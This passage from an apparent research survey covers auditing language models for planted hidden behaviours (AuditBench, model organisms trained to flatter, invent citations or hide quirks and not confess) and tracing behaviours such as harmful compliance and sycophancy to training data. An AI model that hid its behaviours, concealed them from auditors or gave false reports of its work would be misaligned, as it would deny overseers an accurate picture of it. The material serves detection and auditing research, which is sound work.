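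In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour through synthetic document fine-tuning on 40,000 documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4. The other half learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained every model not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates evasive answers, or KTO, which also penalises example confessions.

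The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The next table shows how much this rate changed, on average, when the agent also had one of five tools that read or alter activations.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Trained not to confess with SFT | Trained not to confess with KTO |
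|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Less than 1 point either way | −3.8 points |

A developer who tested these tools only on the models in the top left cell would conclude that they help the agent, but one who tested them only on KTO models would conclude that they hinder it. The agent's success rate, averaged over all the tools in the benchmark, was 51.3% on the models in the top left cell and 22.2% on those in the bottom right.

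The interpretability tools sometimes made a large difference in individual cases. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs without tools, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with a tool that needs no access to activations. The best tool overall was also of this kind. It makes the model continue many snippets of raw text outside the usual chat format. On document-trained models, it raised the success rate to 86.6% after SFT and 82.6% after KTO. It helped much less on demonstration-trained models, where no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 points after KTO.

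### Documents that come back out

The tool that continues raw text has an advantage on a model trained on documents, because the model may write those documents again. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports how often this happens in a smaller set of document-trained models from the same project, based on Qwen3 14B. Out of 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% had no connection with the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. Multiplying the three figures gives about 3%, so an auditor who collected 100 completions could expect about three to reveal the hidden behaviour in response to an unrelated prompt, which no competent deceptive model would do.

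In a comment on that post, independent researchers described a tool that uses such leaks. It collects many completions and ranks them by how much more probable they are under the model organism than under a trusted reference model. They report an average detection rate of 73% on AuditBench and a rate close to the maximum on the document-trained models.

Model diffing shows the same split. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that keeps only the dominant direction of each weight change. On AuditBench, the method clearly beat earlier ones on models trained on documents but stayed near the baseline on models trained on demonstrations. Both groups have the same 14 hidden behaviours, so a method that isolated hidden behaviours in general should have worked on both. This one may instead isolate the effect of training on thousands of documents about one fictional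 company.

AuditBench alone cannot settle this, because its groups differ in other ways. Even after training against confession, the document-trained models confessed more readily than the others. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that every model showed its behaviour more than the untrained Llama did, but they did not make the behaviour equally strong in each version, so an agent may find a behaviour more often in one version only because that version shows it more often.

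The KTO models also had a defect at first. When Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for anything they had not planted, they found that a fifth contained an invented user message at the end of the model's answer. Nearly all of these came from KTO models, because a bug had replaced the assistant's answers with user messages in 11.2% of the KTO training pairs. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment, so the bug does not affect the figures above.

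### One quirk, seven recipes

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to separate how strong a behaviour is from how the model acquired it. They used two language models with about a billion weights each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, and three harmless quirks: eight false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

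They used three training methods. Two of them, training on documents and training on demonstrations, were also used in AuditBench. The third was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model two answers to a prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They used each method with quirk data alone and with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in, giving six recipes. All six start from a finished chat model, as most model organisms do.

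The seventh recipe, integrated DPO, repeats OLMo's original DPO stage with altered data. OLMo's developers published its training data, including the 378,301 preference pairs used in that stage. Szablewski and colleagues reran the stage after rewriting or adding between 1.2% and 2.4% of the pairs to fit the quirk. In the Italian version, for example, they rewrote the preferred answers in existing pairs about food to favour an Italian dish. A quirk might well enter a commercial model by accident in this way, through a slight slant in a large and otherwise normal dataset.

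Training each of three quirks with seven recipes on two base models gives 42 organisms. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake models with the training data in a different order, and five repeat the submarine quirk with newly generated data, for a total of 61.

### Matching the behaviour

A tool may score higher on one organism than another only because the first shows its quirk more often. To rule this out, the team measured each organism's quirk expression rate, the share of responses to relevant prompts in which the quirk appears. They used 435 prompts per quirk and a language model as the judge. For each recipe, they then adjusted the learning rate and the number of training examples until the rates were about equal.

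| Quirk | Rate in untrained OLMo | Range across the OLMo organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Cake beliefs | 3.2% | 23.4% to 30.6% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 9.2% to 14.5% |
| Submarines | 20.7% | 74.9% to 80.5% |

The submarine row omits the two document-trained models, which the team excluded from the main results. A language model that did not know what to look for identified the quirk from these models' ordinary answers, so finding it with an interpretability tool would have proved little.

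The match is good for submarines, but for Italian food it is looser than it appears from the percentages. The untrained model already favours Italian food in 3.0% of answers, so training added 6.2 points in the weakest organism and 11.5 in the strongest, nearly twice as much. Some of that gap is sampling error, since each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

Matching also makes the recipes differ in other respects. The integrated submarine model was trained on 385,283 preference pairs, while the DPO model trained on quirk data alone needed only 368 pairs and a learning rate four times as high. When the tools score differently on these two models, the cause could be the number of steps, the learning rate, or the ordinary data mixed in with the quirk data. The comparison shows that the recipe as a whole matters, but separating these causes would require experiments that vary one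 part at a time.

### Four tools on equal organisms

Szablewski and colleagues tested four tools on the organisms, with the ancestor as the reference in the main results:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It received activation differences from 20 prompts that had nothing to do with the quirk, and described what they contained.
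- Steering added the average activation difference to the organism while it answered unrelated requests, as in the Activation Difference Lens.
- The logit lens turned the average difference into words.
- The Jacobian lens did the same after a correction for the average effect of the later layers.

For the activation oracle and steering, an investigator model that didn't know the quirk had to guess it, and a judge graded the guess. For the two lenses, a judge that knew the quirk counted the relevant words, which is an easier test to pass.

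To measure how a tool scores by chance, the team had each quirk's judge grade the results for organisms with other quirks. For example, a judge looking for submarines should find none in the results for a model with the cake quirk. For the activation oracle, the upper limit on such false matches was at most 6.4% at one layer and zero at the other. These scores form a useful null distribution because the other organisms, unlike the ancestor, have also been fine-tuned.

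Scores varied a great deal even among models that expressed the quirk almost equally. The next table gives the logit lens results for the OLMo submarine models. The last two columns show the share of probability on words related to the quirk at the last two of the model's 16 layers.

| Training recipe | Expression rate | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
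| DPO, mixed data | 77.5% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| DPO, quirk data only | 74.9% | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed data | 76.6% | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations, quirk data only | 75.2% | 0.3% | 68.7% |

At the last layer, the highest score is about 20 times the lowest, and the model that mentions submarines most often has the lowest score. The ranking also depends on the layer, since the model trained only on demonstrations scores highest at the last layer and lowest at the layer before it. Szablewski and colleagues used each organism's best layer in their main results. An auditor who doesn't know the quirk couldn't choose the layer in the same way.

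No recipe was easiest to detect for every quirk and tool. For Italian food, the recipes' order under the activation oracle and steering was much the same on OLMo and Gemma, but for cakes it changed with the base model. The most consistent result was that integrated DPO had the lowest or second-lowest score with the activation oracle and with steering for nearly every quirk on both base models. The logit lens was an exception for Italian food.

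Sparse autoencoders did so poorly on Gemma that the team left them out of the main comparison. On unrelated prompts, they scored above chance for only one of 12 organisms, and only slightly. They did better on prompts about military subjects, scoring above chance for all five submarine models, but an auditor would have to know the subject already to choose such prompts.

### Learning a quirk from another model

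Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 organisms by distillation, in which a student model learns from answers written by a teacher model. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, so that the quirk could pass only through the content of the answers and not through hidden signals like those that produced the cat-loving model. The team tuned the students' training too, until each student's expression rate was close to its teacher's.

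The activation oracle identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on the trained organisms but only 16.3% on their students, which makes the students about 2.5 times harder to read. The average hides large differences between teachers:

| How the teacher learned the quirk | Success on its students |
|---|---|
| DPO, integrated or later | 5.6% |
| Documents | 21.7% |
| Demonstrations | 28.9% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary organisms are easy to read partly because their training data have an unnatural style. A student is trained only on its teacher's normal writing, which contains the quirk. Dilution could also make students harder to read, because their data include every answer the teacher gave to relevant prompts, and a cake teacher shows its quirk in less than a third of those. But dilution can't explain the differences in the table, because teachers of the same quirk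 show it about equally often, so their students received about the same amount of quirk data. Something else must differ between the answers of a DPO teacher and those of a teacher that learned from demonstrations. Style is a reasonable candidate, but nobody has tested it directly.

When a teacher model had the quirk only through an instruction in its prompt, the tool found the quirk in the student fairly easily, so distillation alone doesn't guarantee a hard test. These students also showed their quirks more often on unrelated prompts, which may have helped the tool.

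Benchmark developers can use less compute by training students of ordinary DPO models instead of using integrated DPO. Integrated DPO took four hours on four large GPUs per run, while ordinary fine-tuning took about half an hour on one GPU. The students were at least as hard for the activation oracle, which averaged 6.0% on them and 10.8% on the integrated models.

### Mixing, data order and the choice of reference

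The ADL team found that mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the readable traces. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, mixing had no consistent effect on the activation oracle's score. Across eight comparisons on OLMo, mixing clearly lowered the score in two, raised it in two, and made little difference in four.

The two results may be compatible. The ADL team's mixing also weakened the false beliefs, while Szablewski and colleagues kept the expression rate fixed, so their mixed models often needed more quirk data. The mixed DPO model for cakes was trained on about 6,750 quirk examples, compared with 2,688 for the unmixed one. Mixing may hide a quirk largely by weakening it. If so, mixing would hide the quirk less once further training restored the quirk's strength. The studies also used different types of unrelated data.

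In three sets of cake models that differed only in the order of their training data, the scores within nearly every recipe were close together. This is limited evidence that data order matters little, because the tools found little in the cake models under most recipes, and scores near zero have little room to vary. There are no such repeats for the submarine models, where the gaps in scores were much larger. Changing the source of the submarine data made the quirk harder to detect under every recipe the team tried. The original data was adapted from existing datasets, and the replacement consisted of pairs that a language model had written from scratch.

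The choice of reference model also changed the results. Szablewski and colleagues used two references, the ancestor from before OLMo's DPO stage and a sibling that had been through the ordinary version of that stage. The activation oracle and steering scored roughly the same with both references in most cases, but the logit lens scores often differed greatly. The lens reads one average direction, so with the ancestor as the reference it cannot separate the quirk from the other effects of DPO.

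The sibling is nearly a matched control for the integrated Italian model. Both models went through the same DPO stage with the same prompts, and they differ only in the rewritten answers and the order of the data. Few model organisms have such a good reference available without extra work.

### Damage that the expression rate misses

Two model organisms can show a quirk equally often and still differ in how well they do everything else. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) gives the example of two cake models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, one of which answers ordinary questions normally while the other repeats itself. Wang and colleagues measured the cake quirk in about 71% of both models' responses, whereas Szablewski and colleagues had found rates of around 30% or less in their OLMo cake models. Two models can evidently match on one set of prompts with one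 judge even if that rate is a poor guide to their behavior elsewhere.

They propose checking every organism on three points besides the behaviour itself, always in comparison with its base model:

1. General ability, measured by MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, which grades answers in conversation.
2. Natural reasoning. A judge sees worked solutions to school maths problems and has to tell which come from the organism. The score is 2 × (1 − the judge's accuracy), up to a maximum of 1, so guessing gives 1.0 and 75% accuracy gives 0.5.
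3. Natural activations. This is the share of words decoded by the Activation Difference Lens that have nothing to do with the planted behaviour.

They also test the behaviour with the trigger removed, to check that the model organism hasn't learned to behave that way all the time. None of the 11 earlier projects they surveyed fully reported chat quality.

To see whether such damage affects the tools, Wang and colleagues took 80 of the car-buying models from *Pando*, the benchmark with hidden decision rules, and trained new versions with the same rules. The originals had learned by imitation to answer with a single "yes" or "no". Their MT-Bench scores were 85.7% of the base model's, and their reasoning scored only 0.47, meaning the judge recognised it about 77% of the time. The new versions, trained with DPO, recovered much of the lost ability and natural reasoning.

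Wang and colleagues then ran nine tools on both versions and tested whether each tool improved more on the models that had recovered more. The logit lens did, and changes in the validation scores explained an additional 25% of the variation in its improvement. The p-value is far below 0.001, so the result would remain significant after correcting for the nine tools. In *Pando*'s own tests, the logit lens had added almost nothing to the ten observed answers. Damage to the models may have caused part of that failure, although the regression doesn't show that the logit lens does well on the repaired ones.

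### What 19 models can show

Wang and colleagues also looked at 19 OLMo organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The better an organism had kept its general abilities, the more its quirk showed up in the logit lens. The intervals in the table are approximate and assume that the 19 organisms are independent.

| Validation score | Correlation with logit lens success | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
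| MMLU | +0.76 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| MT-Bench | +0.61 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Natural reasoning | +0.58 | 0.1 to 0.8 |

The first correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, and the data can't show which of the three scores matters most. The organisms also aren't independent, since they have only three quirks between them. The submarine models may have kept more of their abilities because they needed less training, and submarines may also be easier to detect than cakes for some unrelated reason. The 19 organisms would then show a strong correlation even if general ability made no difference within any one quirk. This is plausible because the cake models trained with DPO or demonstrations needed several times as many examples as their submarine counterparts. Correlations within each quirk would avoid the problem, but each would rest on only five to seven models.

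The results from Wang and colleagues' own organisms suggest no general rule. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to show one of three biases on medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. An AI agent then audited the 163 organisms that had learned their bias well enough. The Jacobian lens revealed more about the race bias in organisms that had kept more medical knowledge (a correlation of +0.49), but less about the gender bias in organisms that had kept more of their chat quality (−0.40). The full analysis contains 90 such correlations, so four or five would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone, but these two are probably too strong to be due to chance. However, 58 of the 163 organisms are blends of a DPO-trained organism with its base model, and blends of the same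 organism are not really independent observations.

A simpler factor, how often the organisms mentioned the bias in their own reasoning, predicted the agent's success better. When the agent could only talk to the organisms, its scores correlated with this frequency at +0.79. The organisms mentioned the bias in 79% of biased answers for race, 44% for gender and 9% for age, and the agent also did best on race, then gender, then age.

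Even if validation scores don't predict what a tool will find, they are useful for identifying organisms that are too damaged to represent a real model. Researchers disagree about how many organisms are that damaged. Arcadia Alignment found that most of the organisms it tested followed instructions less well and had less consistent preferences than their base models. In the comments, one AuditBench developer replied that the Qwen models had been trained without reasoning, which would explain their broken reasoning, and that the main results used other models. In their own check of three of the corrected Llama models, Sheshadri and colleagues found that the models kept 95.4% of the base model's performance on instruction-following tests.

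Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over imitation, and they advise against mixing in chat data, because their organisms picked up its style. With one chat dataset, the share of maths solutions written as bullet lists rose from 1.5% to 11.1%. They also recommend moving the finished organism's weights part of the way back towards the base model:

new weights = (1 − q) × base weights + q × organism's weights

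For one organism with the age bias, setting q to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before, while moving towards the base model restored most of the lost medical accuracy. When q was 0.6 or lower, the bias was too weak to count.

### Too easy, or too alike?

Current benchmarks may be too easy and make the tools look better than they are. The evidence for this is that the document-trained models in AuditBench sometimes recite their secrets, and that tools score poorly on integrated and distilled models. If a quirk becomes harder to find as its training looks more like ordinary training, then high scores on narrowly trained model organisms are weak evidence of how well the tools would work on commercial models.

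But many standard organisms are already hard to read. The tools found little in most of the cake models, and few helped with the AuditBench models that learned from demonstrations and KTO. The *Pando* models suggest that damage from training can also make a quirk harder to read, so a more realistic organism is sometimes easier. Nobody knows how a large model would store a behaviour that arises by accident, so a low score on an integrated model with a billion weights does not show how well the tools would work on a commercial model.

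The second reading, that the benchmarks are usable if developers vary the recipes and match the behaviour, fits the results better. A score on organisms from one recipe can mislead in either direction. Adding more organisms of the same kind doesn't help much, for the same reason that more prompts don't replace more models. Suppose a tool's detection rate varies between recipes with a standard deviation of 20 points, and results on single models within a recipe vary with a standard deviation of 40. For n models spread evenly over r recipes, the standard error of the average rate is

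√(20²/r + 40²/n)

The formula gives 20.7 points for 56 models from one recipe and 9.3 points for 56 models spread over seven recipes. These numbers are invented, and the formula is optimistic because it treats the recipe behind a real hidden behaviour as one more draw from the same collection. The example still shows why Szablewski and colleagues ask benchmark developers to test each tool across many recipes and to report expression rates as a minimum standard.

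Matching models on how strongly they express a quirk makes the score less useful to auditors who want to know how a tool will perform in practice. A recipe that produces strong quirks may also be common, and matching removes the advantage that strength gives the tool. A benchmark could report two scores, one at equal expression to compare recipes and one at each recipe's natural strength.

Researchers can also test a tool on behaviours that nobody planted. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a tool that briefly trains 3 to 25% of a model's weights on a suspected behaviour, which brings the behaviour out more strongly in models that already have it. The tool distinguished model organisms from controls that lacked only the hidden behaviour. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3 14B. The paper then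 applies the tool to two known faults of public models: Gemma 3 27B's apparent distress in long conversations and Qwen3.6 35B's false reports of having run code. Researchers can confirm both faults in ordinary conversations, and neither fault depends on a training recipe that they chose.

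## Retraining without the data that an explanation blames

When a behaviour arose by accident, researchers don't have a known cause to check explanations against, but they can still test a claim that certain training examples produced it. If a method attributes the behaviour to those examples, researchers can retrain the model without them and see whether the behaviour weakens. The original model is then the treated model and the retrained one is the reference, as in experiments that insert texts into the training data, except that here researchers have the explanation before they create the pair. The test requires the training data and enough compute to repeat at least one stage of training.

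### One set of runs for every example

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues applied the idea to single documents in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). They defined the counterfactual memorization of a document x as

average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

where performance is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly. Training one pair of models for each document would not work, because random variation between two runs hides the effect of a single document, and a collection of two million documents would need two million pairs.

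Zhang and colleagues instead trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. About 100 of the models therefore trained on any given document and about 300 did not, so the same 400 runs provide both averages, with and without the document, for every document. Rankings from separate groups of only 96 models agreed closely.

In an invented example, there are four documents, A to D, and D is nearly a copy of C. Six models each train on a different pair of documents. A model predicts 80% of a document's tokens if it trained on that document or a near copy, and 30% otherwise.

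| Trained on | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on C |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80% | 30% |
| A and C | 80% | 80% |
| A and D | 80% | 80% |
| B and C | 30% | 80% |
| B and D | 30% | 80% |
| C and D | 30% | 80% |

For A, the two averages are 80% and 30%, so its memorization score is 50 points. For C, the models trained with it average 80% and those trained without it average (30 + 80 + 80)/3 ≈ 63%, so its score is 17 points. Models trained on C learn it as well as models trained on A learn A, but C's score is lower because training on D can substitute for training on C.

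The same happens in real data. Among documents with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the number of near-duplicates and the memorization score. If a document has ten near copies and each model trains on a random quarter of the data, about 94% of the models trained without the document will have trained on at least one copy. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) reports that near-duplicates greatly reduce this score even for texts that can be extracted almost word for word. A low score therefore means that removing this one document would change little, and it is weak evidence that the document's contents are safe.

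The 400 runs also show how training on one document affects accuracy on another. For example, a news agency's report about a book by Benedict XVI raised accuracy on another website's nearly identical report by 12 points.

### Predicting the outcome of retraining

Even a few hundred runs are too many for a large model. Most methods of training data attribution therefore estimate each example's influence from the gradients or activations of one or a few trained models. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a way to check such estimates against real retraining, called the linear datamodeling score:

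1. Train a model on each of many random subsets of the training data.
2. Choose a test input, and predict each model's output on it by adding up the method's scores for the examples in that model's subset.
3. Rank the subsets by predicted output and by actual output, and compute the correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if they agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.
4. Repeat for other test inputs and average the results.

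Park and colleagues say 100 to 500 models are enough for this. Fitting the best possible scores directly to retraining outcomes can take tens or hundreds of thousands of models.

Adding up scores assumes that each example contributes the same amount whatever else is in the subset. In the invented case, suppose a method explains accuracy on C by giving C and D one point each and A and B none. It correctly predicts that the model trained on A and B will have the lowest accuracy, but it also predicts that the model trained on C and D will do best, when that model actually ties with four others. The correlation is 0.77, and no set of individual scores could raise it to 1. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) also notes that individual scores lose some of the joint effects of examples.

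Randomness in training also lowers the result. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of the effect for the ordinary correlation coefficient:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here R is the number of training runs per subset, and λ is the variance from the random seed divided by the variance from the choice of subset. For an image classifier, λ was 3.43, so even a perfect method would score only 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For two language models, λ was 0.19 and 0.39, so with five runs per subset, seed variance would lower the score by less than 4%. Training more subsets does not remove this bias, but Vary and colleagues correct for it by estimating λ from as few as two runs per subset. They could then reproduce the usual five-run score with a half to a fifth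 of the retraining.

### A harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

An auditor worried about one behaviour may need only a short list of the training examples most responsible for it. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, tests such a list on a fault that nobody planted. OLMo 2 7B refused many harmful requests before its preference training (DPO). Afterwards it complied with some of them if the user added a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". In one example, the compliance rate rose from 0% to 95%.

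To find the cause, Goodfire collected 150 such requests that the earlier checkpoint refused and the later one answered. It ran both replies to each request through the earlier checkpoint and subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer. It then averaged these differences into one direction, which it calls a probe. Goodfire computed the same difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 DPO training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched the probe. In the top-ranked pairs, the request was harmful, the preferred answer complied, and the rejected one refused.

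Goodfire then repeated the DPO stage from the earlier checkpoint with altered data and tested the results on 120 requests from real conversations:

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from four of the 20 source models | 84% |

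Two other rankings reduced the behaviour less than the probe did at 30,000 pairs. One used a language model to judge how much more toxic the preferred answer was than the rejected one, and the other compared gradients. Both did better than the probe when Goodfire removed the smallest number of pairs, so the probe's advantage depends on how much data is removed. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the language model.

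Removing the top-ranked pairs is the best test of the claim that they caused the behaviour. Swapping their answers keeps the prompts and dataset size the same, but it also adds thousands of new examples of refusals, which could reduce harmful answers even if the original pairs had no effect. The 84% is even harder to interpret. If all 20 source models contributed equally, dropping four would remove about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% for the top 30,000. Goodfire also tried several rankings for choosing the four models, and 84% is the best result.

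### Removing the same amount at random

Removing any data leaves a smaller dataset with a different mixture of subjects, and usually means fewer training steps. The behaviour might weaken for those reasons alone, so researchers also need to train a control model after removing the same number of examples at random. Goodfire included this control in its filtering experiment.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) used retraining to compare several methods of tracing emergent misalignment to training examples. The standard method, influence functions, estimates how a training example affects a particular answer. It combines a gradient showing how the answer depends on the model's weights with one showing how the example would change those weights, and corrects for the curvature of the training loss. The Concept Influence method replaces the answer with the activation of a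 concept, represented for instance by a probe direction for "evil" or a sparse autoencoder feature. This should find examples that promote the concept rather than examples that share words with one answer.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad, then removed the examples that each method ranked highest and trained again. Removing the examples chosen by Concept Influence lowered the model's "evil" score most effectively on all four. A much simpler method, which measures only how far an example's activations point in the concept's direction, often did about as well and took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence. However, it sometimes failed completely when the bad examples were maths mistakes, which have little obvious connection with evil.

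Half of each dataset was harmless, so a method could do well just by telling good examples from bad ones. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) made the task harder in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* by using 5,900 examples of career advice, all of them bad. They trained OLMo 3 7B 12 times per condition, with different seeds and data orders.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
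| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | Almost unchanged |
| The most influential 20% | About 40% |
| The least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

The random removal shows that losing a fifth of the data makes little difference by itself. The last row is better evidence, since a smaller dataset would hardly explain a rise in misalignment. The results barely changed when Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant.

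They also found that recognising bad examples is a different task from finding influential ones. On a mixture of good and bad advice, a standard safety classifier identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.9171 for influence functions. Yet filtering by influence changed the model's misalignment at least as much as filtering with the classifier.

An attribution also applies mainly to the model that produced it. Influence scores from two OLMo runs with different seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for one dataset and sometimes negative for the others. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data using another model's scores, the effect was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores.

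### When no small group is to blame

Retraining a model without the examples that a method identifies as the cause of a behaviour may leave that behaviour unchanged, even if it does come from the data. The method may have identified the wrong examples, or the remaining data may contain enough of the same signal to replace them.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked OLMo 3 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. They ranked the DPO data with Goodfire's method and removed up to 60,000 of about 260,000 pairs, but the behaviour did not weaken.

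Further training runs suggest that the cause is spread throughout the data. In about half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small Qwen model that gives in to users far less often. Training on 75,000 random pairs from this half was enough to produce the full effect. When trained on all the pairs from this half, the model gave in 35% of the time. When every label in those pairs was reversed, it gave in 0.6% of the time. The two datasets contain the same text, so the labels must have caused the difference, even though hardly any single pair shows a model giving in to a user.

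Blank and colleagues also tried to pick the 25,000 pairs that would make a model most sycophantic. With OLMo's own training settings, these pairs had no more effect than 25,000 random ones. Both sets made the model more sycophantic, so the selection would have looked successful without the random set for comparison. Models can pick up some traits from training data even after researchers have filtered out every visible sign of them, so reading the examples cannot establish whether they cause a trait.

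What a network learns may often depend on many training examples rather than a few. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) reports that no small subset of examples was critical to learning the concepts that probes found in a network's hidden layers.

### The right data, the wrong mechanism

Retraining can confirm that certain data caused a behaviour without confirming how the model produces it. For example, Goodfire's filtering experiment would have had the same result if the probe direction merely correlated with whatever the model uses. The evidence about mechanism comes from a separate steering test. Adding the direction to the earlier checkpoint made it comply with harmful requests, but only when the requests included a formatting instruction.

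In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) summarised a model's refusals as a weighted sum of 75 autoencoder features, then estimated how each of 200 training pairs would change the weights. Retraining without pairs that mainly affected unintended features raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points. But on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, the weighted sum correctly predicted whether the model would refuse only 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common answer. Such a weak description of the model's refusals might still help to identify bad training pairs.

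Other researchers have traced a component of the network, rather than its behaviour, to training examples. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text and "A" appears again, these heads make "B" more likely. In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights, the researchers estimated which training examples most helped the heads to form. They then repeated part of pretraining but ignored the gradients from up to 10% of the examples, which kept the order of the data and the number of steps the same. Leaving out the influential examples delayed the heads' formation, while leaving out random ones had almost no effect. Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML code and strings of meaningless characters.

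The heads still ended up about as strong, so these examples affected when the heads formed more than whether they formed. The models' ability to use earlier parts of a text also rose and fell with the heads' strength, which Chen and colleagues take as causal evidence that the heads produce that ability. But repetitive text could strengthen the heads and the ability independently. Retraining without the examples changes everything the model would have learned from them, so isolating the heads' contribution requires intervening on the heads themselves.

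## Unplanned differences between paired models

Comparing two models supports a conclusion about the planted property only if nothing else explains the difference between them. A lower learning rate, for example, caused Khilar's two false alarms. Chance and side effects of the planted data can also create differences beyond the planted property. If the reference model has acquired the property too, the two models can differ less than intended.

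### Two runs on the same data

Sellam and colleagues tested how well their 25 copies of BERT could tell which person a pronoun refers to in sentences about 60 occupations. Every copy was about 63% accurate, but the correlation between a copy's gender bias and the real share of men and women in each occupation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, depending mostly on the seed.

They then trained each copy further on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and the new range was 0.0 to 0.4. They compared each treated model with the copy it was trained from, and the reduction was significant (p = 0.001). If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with roughly these ranges, a researcher who compared one treated copy with one untreated copy from a different seed would find the treated copy more biased nearly one time in five.

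A single pair gives only one number, which combines three:

observed difference = effect of the planted property + accident of the treated run − accident of the reference run

Further tests on the same two models cannot separate the effect of the planted property from accidental differences between the models. A second reference model can, because the difference between two reference models contains no effect of the planted property. Starting both models in a pair from the same checkpoint also helps. If the accidental variation in each model's score has a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between the two models' variations is ρ, the difference between them has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). For σ = 10 points, this is 14.1 points for unrelated runs and 6.3 points for runs with a correlation of 0.8.

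*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten pretraining runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million weights. Models of the same size had similar accuracy but often answered individual questions differently. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which means that two models would disagree on more than a third of the questions in a test with four equally common answers. Two of the ten models at the largest size had sudden jumps in training loss and ended up clearly worse than the rest, so using either as the reference model would have been misleading. However, probes for grammar and other linguistic information gave similar results across seeds. Chance variation depends on the measurement, so researchers need to estimate it for the method they are testing.

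Even a fixed seed does not guarantee a close match. The *PolyPythias* release includes three models that were meant to differ from the original Pythia 160M only in their starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) examined the earliest checkpoints and found that all three had the same starting weights as the original. The intended weights had affected only the optimiser, which kept a record of one gradient computed from them. This small difference grew during training, and the final models were as far from the original as models trained on the same data in a different order.

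Tang and colleagues also retrained the original model with the same seed, but on 8 GPUs instead of 32, and the retrained model diverged from the original too. A newer version of the training software lowered the learning rate on a different schedule and changed the model's behaviour further. Researchers should therefore train both models in a pair with the same hardware and software, and compare their first checkpoints instead of relying on the labels. Models have less time to diverge during fine-tuning, which may be why Szablewski and colleagues found stable scores when they reshuffled their cake models' data.

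### Two ways to add on a clock face

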